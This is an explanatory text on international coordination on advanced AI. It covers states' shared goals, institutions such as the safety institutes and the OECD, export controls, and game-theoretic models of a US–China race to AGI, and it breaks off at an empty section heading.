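# Goals and objectives of international coordination on advanced AI

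## What are the goals of international coordination on advanced AI?

International coordination on advanced AI is the adjustment by states of their conduct towards common goals for the most capable AI systems. It ranges from sponsoring a scientific report together to refusing, as a group, to sell certain machines to a rival. This branch of diplomacy is young. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, describe a burst of activity in late 2023. In October the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and soon afterwards the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. In November the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

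States coordinate on advanced AI for three broad purposes. The first is to develop a shared understanding of what the systems can do. The second is to have developers build the systems reliably and to gain some say over who obtains them. The third is to limit the harm that AI does and to respond together when harm occurs.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, define coordination as acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals separately and in parallel, collaboration as pursuing such goals jointly, and cooperation as either of the two. Other writers define these terms differently, and policy debates usually use "coordination" broadly, for both separate and joint work. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed, is coordination even in the narrower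 sense, because it declared a shared intent but set up no joint effort. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise.

### Advanced AI and the actors around it

The term "advanced AI" has no agreed definition. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses it for highly capable, general-purpose systems, where one system can write software, help with chemistry and produce text or video. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also includes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. The narrower definition is easier to use because it covers systems that exist, but those systems change each year. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and Ho and colleagues observed that the frontier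 models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. This makes it difficult to draft an agreement, because a rule tied to a fixed level of capability soon covers ordinary products, while a rule that moves with the frontier stops covering older systems that are no less dangerous than before.

The effects of these systems cross borders because few countries can build them, but people almost anywhere can use them over the internet. Klein and Patrick doubt that states can easily contain access within their borders. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. Ho and colleagues therefore conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the country that regulates. They also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At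 that rate, a model with a dangerous ability that three or four companies can afford to train today would cost a hundredth as much in four years, putting it within reach of many more organisations.

One government's decisions about AI can also affect people in other countries. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), two of the most capable American models were unavailable to customers worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, not for any technical or business reason.

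The United States and China matter more than other states. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The two governments have had little official contact on AI, but Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries.

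The companies are actors in their own right. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the frontier laboratories have the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into those models' strengths and weaknesses. A government that wants to know what a model can do usually has to ask the firm that made it. In June 2026 France, as host of the G7 summit at Évian, invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to meet the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented.

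Governments have tried to build some of this knowledge themselves through AI safety institutes. The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* defines these as state-backed, technocratic domestic bodies that focus on safety and have several functions, including standard-setting. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, but its domestic standing is less settled. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the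 scheme will connect to CAISI's evaluations.

Among international bodies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy economies, has the widest reach on paper. Its principles on accountability and transparency influence policy in more than 70 countries, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge. The United Nations brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a second session is due in New York in May 2027. The two leading powers also have their own projects. The United States leads Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories aim to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

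### Three goals, and how they have fared

Much of what these actors might want from one another falls under three goals: shared understanding, reliable development with managed proliferation, and limiting harm.

Shared understanding is knowledge of AI capabilities and risks that several states have and know the others have. For example, two governments might each secretly conclude that a new model could help someone attack a power grid. Neither has much reason to propose joint limits while it suspects that the other sees the model only as a commercial product. Once each knows that the other has reached the same conclusion, they have something to negotiate about.

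The best example of success is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The United Kingdom led 28 countries and the EU in launching it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that it had accomplished a great deal in a short time, though with a narrow scope, a limited set of participants and a brief mandate. The UN's scientific panel now offers governments a second source of common evidence. Agreement among governments has lagged behind the reports. Joris de Mooij wrote in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, September 2026) that governments and companies still had no consensus on the risks, the safeguards needed, or who should set them. Participants in a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were more hopeful. They saw the various forums converging on a list of concerns, such as biosecurity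 and job disruption, partly because of the big reports. Both views can be true, because it is much easier to agree on a list of concerns than on how serious each one is and what to do about it.

Reliable development means building AI systems that do what their makers intend, with safeguards that others have good reason to trust. Managed proliferation means steering who gets powerful AI, when and on what terms, rather than letting it spread freely or banning it completely. Neither goal is enough alone, because a perfectly reliable model is still dangerous in the wrong hands, and a badly built one can cause an accident even if only one careful government has it. The two belong together because both aim to prevent harm through how systems are built and supplied.

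States have coordinated most concretely on the supply side. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict the sale to China of certain AI chips or the equipment for making them. A few countries dominate the semiconductor supply chain, so if only one of them imposed controls, China could buy from the others. The three countries have succeeded in coordinating with each other, but their controls may not achieve containment. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls can delay the technology's spread but may not prevent it permanently. This coordination is also directed against China, which is unlikely to consider it a success.

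On the development side, the G7's Hiroshima Process has been disappointing. It produced the 2023 principles mentioned above and a code of conduct for developers, and later a framework under which companies report on their practices. An update to that framework came out in May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. But when G7 leaders met in Évian the following month, Tanner and colleagues note, their texts did not refer to the process. The framework still exists, but a voluntary code depends heavily on political attention, which the G7's own leaders did not give it at Évian.

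The third goal, limiting and responding to harms, covers promises to keep AI out of certain uses, warnings between governments, and joint action in an emergency. In November 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues treat this as a case of rivals acting together because neither could reduce the risk alone. The agreement is a real but narrow success, because each side carries it out inside a command system the other cannot inspect, and neither government is likely to have badly wanted to hand the decision to a machine.

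States still lack a dependable, agreed channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Incident sharing came up at the Évian summit, but the commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe from it concern children's safety online. The nuclear field has had a formal notification procedure since the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident of 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. That date fits the thesis of Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Waiting is especially harmful for this goal, because a warning system built after an accident does nothing for the victims of that accident.

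### Goals, functions and institutions

Debate about AI diplomacy often starts with a proposal for an organisation, when it should start with goals. In spring 2023 the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee work on superintelligence. Others wanted an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It helps to separate the goals, functions and institutions in such proposals. A goal is a state of affairs that governments want to bring about. A function is a kind of work that helps achieve it, such as research or inspection. An institution is a body that does the work.

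The Biological Weapons Convention shows why it matters to distinguish goals and institutions from functions. The treaty had a clear goal, a world without such weapons, and its regular review conferences were institutions of a sort. But it lacked the function of verification, with no formal process for inspecting or verifying compliance. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the treaty, and the programme came to light only through defectors, according to the case study in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

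An institution can also exist for decades before it performs its best-known function well. States founded the IAEA in 1957. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Anyone who proposes "an IAEA for AI" might reasonably specify which period of the agency's history they mean.

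The table relates four common functions to the goals. Monitoring here means observing activity, whether or not anyone has promised anything. Verification means using evidence to check whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised.

| Function | Shared understanding | Reliable development and managed proliferation | Limiting and responding to harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Central: finds out what systems can do | Central: produces safeguards and tests | Helpful: yields defences and countermeasures |
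| Standard-setting | Helpful: gives states common terms and comparable tests | Central: tells developers what good practice is | Helpful: fixes what counts as a serious incident or a forbidden use |
| Monitoring | Helpful: keeps the common picture up to date | Helpful: tracks chips, models and their users | Central: detects trouble early |
| Verification | Marginal: there is little to comply with | Central wherever states make binding promises | Central for limits and bans, marginal in an emergency |

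Each function serves more than one goal, and its importance changes from column to column, with verification changing the most. States can write a joint scientific report without inspecting each other, but they may refuse to sign a limit on development if they cannot tell who is cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that the political feasibility of agreements can depend on how far states can determine whether others comply.

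The same reasoning counts against a single world body for AI. Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex", a loose collection of overlapping arrangements with no one in charge, like the one for climate change. They argue that different functions need different members. A scientific assessment benefits from including everyone, while other tasks may be feasible only in a small group that has the relevant technology or can move quickly. Much can also begin without a treaty, through declarations and norms that strengthen over time. They acknowledge that overlapping bodies leave gaps and duplicate each other's work, and that a government that dislikes the rules in one forum can look for another with rules it prefers.

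### Other maps of the field

Other authors divide the field differently from the three goals used here. Ho and colleagues start with functions and list eight. Four concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. They then rate whether each function serves each of four objectives, using yes, no or maybe.

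For the objective of safe development and use, the paper answers yes to consensus-building, norms and help with implementation, but only maybe to safety research. An international research project would be worthwhile if it sped up progress or spread the results further, but it might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models need their work. Monitoring compliance is also a maybe for safety, but a firm yes for the separate objective of managing geopolitical risk factors. According to the paper, monitoring is most needed where states have reasons to undercut each other's commitments. A country that adopts a safety standard in its own interest needs less monitoring than one that fears falling behind.

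None of the three goals corresponds directly to that geopolitical objective. Rivalry appears there as an obstacle to coordination, but reducing it is not one of the aims. Ho and colleagues also list two objectives that the three goals omit. One is to spread beneficial technology to societies that commercial developers serve badly. The other is to harmonise regulation, which is partly a matter of trade, since a developer may decline to export to a country whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. Their list of eight functions does not include emergency response, which the three goals do cover. They wrote in 2023, when the pressing task was to design rules, and they focus mostly on prevention.

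Emergency response does appear in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos. They sort the field by type of institution and arrive at seven models:

- scientific consensus-building, as in the IPCC
- political consensus-building and norm-setting, as in the G7 or the OECD
- coordination of policy and regulation, as in the International Civil Aviation Organization
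- enforcement of standards or restrictions, as in the IAEA's inspections
- stabilisation and emergency response, as in the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries
- international joint research, as in the particle physics laboratory CERN
- distribution of benefits or access, as in Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries

The review covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions, spread very unevenly across purposes. Maas and Villalobos describe proposals for enforcement as particularly widespread, many of them variations on the IAEA. They found relatively few proposals for stabilisation and emergency response, and critics had hardly begun to respond to them as a result. Practical work in this area was also scarce at Évian.

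Their scheme separates scientific consensus, which is agreement about the facts, from political consensus, which is agreement about how to respond to them. The three goals tend to blur this distinction. A government can accept every finding in a report on AI risk and still reject the policy its neighbours draw from it, so political agreement is a step between shared understanding and reliable development that is not named in the three goals. The seven models also overlap. One proposal in the review, by Andrea Miotti, would create the world's only facility for advanced AI research and pair it with a global moratorium on systems above a set threshold of computing power. It combines joint research with enforcement, and because it would share only breakthroughs that had proved safe, it would also control distribution.

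A catalogue of institutions is incomplete, as the paper acknowledges, because creating a new body is only one approach to international governance. A jurisdiction with a large market can pass a domestic law that has effects beyond its borders, and states can apply existing international law to AI or adapt the organisations they already have. Some treaties work through shared expectations and have no organisation, and the nuclear understanding of November 2024 likewise needed no new secretariat.

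Ho and colleagues, Maas and Villalobos, and Klein and Patrick (who divide the work into knowledge, standards, benefits and collective security) all treat the distribution of benefits as a separate category. Under the three goals, benefit sharing is mainly a means, something that states with advanced AI can offer in return for commitments. This fairly describes the view from a country with frontier laboratories, but a government without any may regard access to the technology as the purpose of coordination and safety commitments as what it gives in return. In the written consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

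## Why would rival states coordinate, and when would they refuse?

Governments that want the same thing from AI can still fail to get it. A promise to develop AI more slowly or more carefully is harder to make than the American and Chinese promise on nuclear weapons, because a government that keeps it when others don't may fall behind.

Rival states developing advanced AI face a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had held back together. A fishing fleet that halves its catch to save the stock loses income, and the stock still collapses if the other fleets carry on. With AI, states are tempted by the first-mover advantage. A state that obtains a decisive AI capability before its rival could gain new markets, military superiority and influence over technical standards. The danger is shared because the effects of AI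 cross borders.

Rival states have a reason to coordinate when the danger they share outweighs what each could gain by racing ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make that comparison exact. It shows what a government would have to believe for restraint to be in its own interest, though it cannot predict what the government will do.

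### The two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American policy research organisation RAND Corporation, reduces the race to four quantities. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. In its model, two countries each choose a pace of development once, without knowing the other's choice. Each can choose a cautious baseline or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to managing risk.

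One country then gets AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, which includes whatever a latecomer gains by adopting the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for misuse, loss of control over the system, and conflict between great powers.

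Suppose first that the rival is cautious. Caution then pays 0.5A + 0.5B, while acceleration pays (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that acceleration pays better whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Accelerating raises a state's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and A − B is how much better winning is than losing. The product of the two is the state's expected gain from accelerating, and c is what it loses by accelerating.

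If the rival accelerates, caution yields xA + (1 − x)B − c and acceleration yields 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The rival has already imposed the loss c on everyone, so it appears in both expressions and drops out of the comparison. Acceleration is better as long as first place is worth more than second. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will therefore accelerate too, however large c is.

When the temptation exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though each would gain c if both were cautious. When the temptation is below c, the game is a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing course alone, but both countries prefer mutual caution.

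The table shows the payoffs for the illustrative values A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. Each cell lists country 1's payoff first, then country 2's.

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs for any c | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 5.8 − c, 8.2 − c | 5.3, 7.7 | 3.8, 6.2 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 8.2 − c, 5.8 − c | 7.7, 5.3 | 6.2, 3.8 |
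| Accelerates | Accelerates | 7 − c, 7 − c | 6.5, 6.5 | 5, 5 |

The temptation here is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. When c is 0.5, accelerating raises a country's payoff from 7 to 7.7 if its rival is cautious, and from 5.3 to 6.5 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each gets 6.5 instead of the 7 it would get if both stayed cautious. When c is 2, accelerating against a cautious rival lowers a country's payoff from 7 to 6.2, so if both are already cautious, neither gains by accelerating. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets only 3.8 by staying cautious and 5 by accelerating too.

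Even in the coordination game, a cautious country is betting that its rival will be cautious too. With c at 2, a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to be cautious. In general, the probability it needs is the temptation divided by c, so 10% would be enough if c were 12, but the country would need to be almost certain if c were only just above 1.2.

The two games require different diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise is worthless unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or a better deal for whoever comes second. In a coordination game, the payoffs already favour restraint, but each government needs assurance that the other will also hold back.

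### When the race lasts many rounds

Governments often revise their AI policies, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − p and ends the game. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each earns C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns F and the cautious country earns E.

If each country picks a pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives, its total payoff is the one-shot payoff plus p/(1 − p) times its interim return. Mutual caution is then stable when

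((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The term in square brackets, the temptation minus the cost, was 0.7 in the illustrative dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side shrinks to about 0.08. States can therefore stay cautious even in a dilemma, if caution brings them slightly more before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would.

A cautious country may well earn less, since a country whose companies release products faster can expect to sell more of them. When c is 2, a value at which caution was stable in the one-shot game, the left side is about −0.09. A lone accelerator would then have a reason to break the agreement if its interim return exceeded C by more than 0.09 a round. Interim profit can therefore matter more than the final prize when AGI is a long way off.

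Caution becomes easier to sustain if countries can react to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate permanently. Abraham and colleagues compare the value of lasting caution with the value of cheating once and living with the consequences. Caution wins when

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

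If all the interim returns are equal, the left side reduces to c and the right side to (1 − p) times the temptation, which shows the effect of the threat most clearly. In the illustrative dilemma, with a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.12, so caution holds. A state that cheats gets a one-round head start, during which AGI will probably not arrive, and then faces a race that makes everyone worse off.

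This calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating within a round. If cheating stays hidden for five rounds, the right side rises to 0.49. After six it is 0.56, which is more than c, so cheating becomes worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues conclude more generally that punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival is not cooperating, which makes methods of verification part of the incentive to coordinate.

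Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with a richer model. Their players are two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can set its speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold.

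Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the smaller rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible. Above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between these two levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and expectations decide which occurs. This middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profit. Faster safety research lowers both levels, which favours restraint.

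One of their examples lies in that middle range. A leader that slows down while its rival is determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Racing earns only about 1.5% more, but a firm that expects no restraint from its rival has no reason to give up the difference.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest models for a fixed time before deploying them, so a firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival can respond. When risk is in the middle range, restraint may survive only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models could shorten the delay. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related model to show that a race can continue forever when monitoring is very noisy, because each firm learns of the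 other's decision to stop too late to stop in time itself. When firms put little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium of that model ends in disaster.

### Unequal rivals and different beliefs

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are equals, and list this among their model's limits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption and model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country that pauses gives safety the highest priority but can still win. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from losing control of the system against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1.

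The table below applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible (σ = 0.1). The entries are the levels of harm from losing control at which each outcome is stable.

| | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal countries | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
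| Leader would win nine times in ten at equal pace | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | Above 3.7 |

A large lead has mixed effects on coordination. At some danger levels, it rules out a mutual pause that evenly matched countries could manage, because the lagging country sees the leader's caution as a chance to catch up, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". But once the danger level exceeds 3.7, both countries pause even without trusting each other, whereas evenly matched countries would still need trust until it reached 8.9. Whether a gap between the United States and China helps therefore depends on how dangerous the lagging country thinks the technology is.

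Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead, using the illustrative numbers, that one government thinks c is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 2. The less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried one expects this and accelerates too, though it would have preferred mutual caution. Both also accelerate if both are worried but each believes the other is not. Shared understanding is meant to correct that mistaken belief.

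Adding more competitors may make a race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a market above a critical size race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the model, consolidation or the entry of a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances.

### Does greater danger deter?

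Abraham and colleagues hold that a larger shared loss makes cooperation more stable. Tan (2025) disagrees in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and the players decide when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would hit both players whoever caused it, so its size cancels out when either compares deploying now with waiting. Greater danger therefore doesn't slow them down, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy although they expect a net loss. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not serve as a useful warning either, because the winner would still take everything.

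The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because the same cancellation occurs in the RAND model whenever the rival accelerates. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, while Abraham and colleagues study a moment when both countries can still choose. On this reading, a shared fear of catastrophe can prevent a race, but may not help stop one already under way unless the two sides can change course together.

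Even for a race under way, the cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a cautious country does nothing to reduce the danger by winning. Suppose instead that c is incurred only if an accelerating country gets AGI first. With the same illustrative numbers, caution against an accelerating rival yields 5.8 − 0.7c, and acceleration yields 7 − c. Once c exceeds 4, caution is better even against a rival that is certain to race. Roussel and colleagues include this idea in their model, which is why both countries in it pause when c is high enough.

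Which assumption fits AI better depends on what happens after one country wins. The caution of the first country to get AGI would matter a great deal if that country could stop others from building dangerous versions, but much less if the loser would finish its reckless project anyway. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model ends when one country succeeds and leaves out what the loser does next.

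All these models also assume that somebody will probably build the technology. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers two rivals who could both decline to build superintelligence. The post sets the payoff from mutual restraint at zero, so building alone is attractive only if the chance of catastrophe is small enough. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be 50%. Fear of losing the race does not affect this threshold, because neither side loses if both hold back. It does matter for trust, since a country that holds back alone can still lose.

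### How large is the first-mover advantage?

The gap between A and B matters more than the size of A. AGI could be enormously valuable without causing a dilemma if the country that came second also received most of the value. In the illustrative dilemma, raising B from 4 to anything above 7.5 would make mutual caution stable, even if the danger stayed the same. Making acceleration a less reliable way to win, by raising x above about 0.42, would also make it stable. Tan similarly concludes that sharing the prize could close the suicide region. Tan's other remedy, making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, would be harder to apply to great powers because no court could collect from them.

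Estimates of the gap differ widely. Tan assumes that the second country gets roughly nothing, because the winner would dominate it militarily and economically. James Fearon's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues against a military advantage on that scale. He doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off any network. If he is right, even a country with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

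If Fearon is right, coming second would be damaging but survivable, and B would be well above zero. The quick spread of past frontier models also suggests this, although a state that obtained a decisive military capability would have good reason to keep it secret. There is little evidence on either side. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the effect of AGI on US–China competition has received less rigorous attention than when and how the technology might arrive.

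Governments act on the advantage they believe exists, even if they misjudge its size. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that fear of a rival's disarming first strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. A modest reduction in the perceived advantage could be just as valuable. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, if the winner takes everything (an advantage of 1), equal countries can sustain a mutual pause once the harm from losing control reaches 1.6. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8.

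A latecomer might even have a second-mover advantage if it could copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes. Abraham and colleagues call this plausible and significant but leave it out of their analysis. In their algebra, if B exceeded A, the temptation would become negative, and caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Each country would then prefer the other to go first. The United States and China may also have different goals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be more focused on spreading AI through its economy than on building the most advanced models. The more their goals differ in this way, the less either country gains by reaching AGI first.

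### Sabotage and nonproliferation

Rivals can also slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of games, each adding a new feature. In the first game, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and reduces stability. The result for repeated play differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that repetition can help cautious countries stay cautious. Given this disagreement, it isn't safe to assume that two rivals will learn to cooperate just because they deal with each other for a long time.

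Root's final model adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and proliferation. These risks could make it possible for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

Nonproliferation is a natural starting point for rivals. If they limited their own development, one of them could lose its lead, but keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists or unstable governments leaves the balance between them roughly unchanged. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while they went on building weapons. Root's result suggests that states could agree to manage the spread of AI before they are ready to limit themselves, and perhaps even if they never are.

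Sabotage could ruin the prospect of coordination, because a country has strong reason to hide its data centres if it expects attacks on them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would help because a state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it.

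### Could a faster race be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) challenge the assumption, made so far in this section, that speed adds to the danger. Their argument concerns technology in general. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress is still risky. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

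This is a good argument against stagnation but a weaker one for a race. In the RAND model, acceleration means moving faster and giving less priority to managing risk. A society could benefit from rapid progress overall and still be worse off if two rivals cut back on testing to get ahead of each other.

Political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a more direct case for speed in the collection she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have got or what they intend. States that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst, and may decide to strike before they fall behind. Kreps points to the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because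 much of the progress is hidden in private code and data.

A quicker transition would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help by simulating how a crisis might unfold and warning leaders how a rival would interpret their next move. Two governments whose systems made similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. Her argument assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that states can see a fair amount of each other's progress, for instance through published evaluations and the scale of computing in use. She concedes that this openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may lose out.

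That concession is the weakest point in her argument. Most of the stability she hopes for comes from transparency, and a race gives each side more reason to be secretive. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. When he wrote in 2025, external testing before a release lasted a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that more mature testing explains part of the change. His evidence is about firms, but states that feared military defeat would be under greater pressure than firms that fear losing customers.

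Brundage also expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is closer to the truth than Kreps, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so hurrying would shorten it only slightly and leave less time to test the systems. Openness would still be useful, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model it also makes restraint easier to sustain.

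## How can states reach a shared understanding of what AI can do?

A government is more likely to hold back on a dangerous technology if it believes the danger is real and expects its rival to believe the same. Two governments can approach this shared understanding through four layers of agreement, each of which makes new decisions possible. The earlier example of a new model that might help someone attack a power grid can illustrate these layers.

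The bottom layer is a set of common definitions and measures. The two governments need to mean the same thing by "help someone attack a power grid" and to test for it in comparable ways. This layer alone lets them reuse each other's tests and write a technical standard.

The next layer is common evidence, meaning both governments have seen the same results and trust whoever produced them. Each can then decide which parts of its own grid to protect first. Countries that can't test models themselves gain the most from this layer. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

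Governments with the same evidence can still disagree about what it means. If the model succeeds in four out of ten simulated attacks, one government may be alarmed, while another may point out that nobody was defending the simulated grid. A common interpretation, the third layer, lets them agree on a threshold at which developers must add safeguards.

At the top layer, each government knows that the other accepts the evidence. Rivals need this layer most, because in the coordination game described earlier, caution makes sense for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival will also be cautious. It can be more confident of this if the rival has publicly accepted that the danger is serious. Reciprocal limits on development depend on this confidence, but technical standards do not.

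Governments don't have to build the layers in order. They could, for example, agree on a threshold before any model comes near it.

### From a single test to an international assessment

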